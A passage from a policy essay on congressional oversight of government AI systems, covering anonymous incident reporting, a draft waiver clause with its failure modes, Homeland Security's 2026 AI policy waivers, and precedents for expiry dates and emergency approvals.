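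Getting people to report incidents is difficult. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 by having NASA, which doesn't punish pilots, collect their reports and remove the names. The aviation regulator also generally imposes no penalty on a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. The armed forces could copy this for near misses, but not for strikes that kill civilians, which need an investigation that identifies the people involved. Congress should also avoid ranking units by their number of reports, because a unit with none may have excellent software or may have analysts who don't report problems.

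### A draft waiver clause

Some waivers are justified. A new jamming technique might make a fielded system useless until engineers change its software, and a full retest could take months. The clause below is an invented example.

| Part | Wording | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | "Only the head of the agency may grant a waiver, in writing and by name. Nobody may waive a ban in this Act." | The approver may be the person who wants the system |
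| Reason | "The waiver shall state which requirement it lifts, the facts that prevent compliance and the safeguard that will replace it." | Officials may use a stock phrase |
| Expiry | "A waiver ends after 90 days. The head of the agency may renew it once." | Renewal may become routine |
| Report | "The agency shall send the waiver to the responsible committees within seven days, and shall publish the number in force every quarter." | The report may not reach the members who need it |
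| Labels | "A decision that a listed use is a pilot, or falls outside this Act, is valid only if it meets the same conditions." | Officials may describe a use so that it never appears on the list |

Homeland Security's AI policy, which took effect in September 2026, has none of the first four protections, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. It forbids improper large-scale monitoring of individuals, but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology notes that these waivers need no independent review, have no expiry date and do not have to be disclosed to Congress or the public. The policy requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide rules. M-25-21 would therefore still apply to waivers of its own safeguards, but probably not to waivers of a ban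 that exists only in the department's policy.

M-25-21 has a milder version of the same problem, because the official who can waive safeguards is also responsible for "championing" the agency's AI goals. An agency head may be just as keen on a system, but has more to lose politically if it goes wrong and can be questioned in public by Congress.

The Los Alamos entry records that the chief AI officer waived the independent review and told OMB, but not why. Requiring a substitute safeguard makes it harder for an official to give an empty reason, because the official has to name something that staff will do.

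Expiry dates don't work when renewal is easy. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was due to expire after a year, but every president since has renewed it. The draft clause therefore allows one renewal, after which the agency must comply, stop using the system or ask Congress for more time. To enforce this limit, Congress could bar spending on any system whose waiver has run out.

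Reports to Congress can fail to reach all its members. In 2011 the Justice Department supplied a classified paper on the bulk collection of phone records for all members to read before they voted to extend the law behind it. The House intelligence committee did not tell other House members that they could read the paper, so many voted without knowing about the programme. The published count of waivers would at least let other members and reporters know that waivers exist.

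In combat, a commander may not be able to wait for the defence secretary's signature. American surveillance law allows the attorney general to approve emergency wiretaps of suspected foreign agents, but requires an application to the special court within seven days. A waiver clause could similarly let a senior commander lift a testing requirement for 72 hours, after which the waiver would end unless the secretary had signed it.
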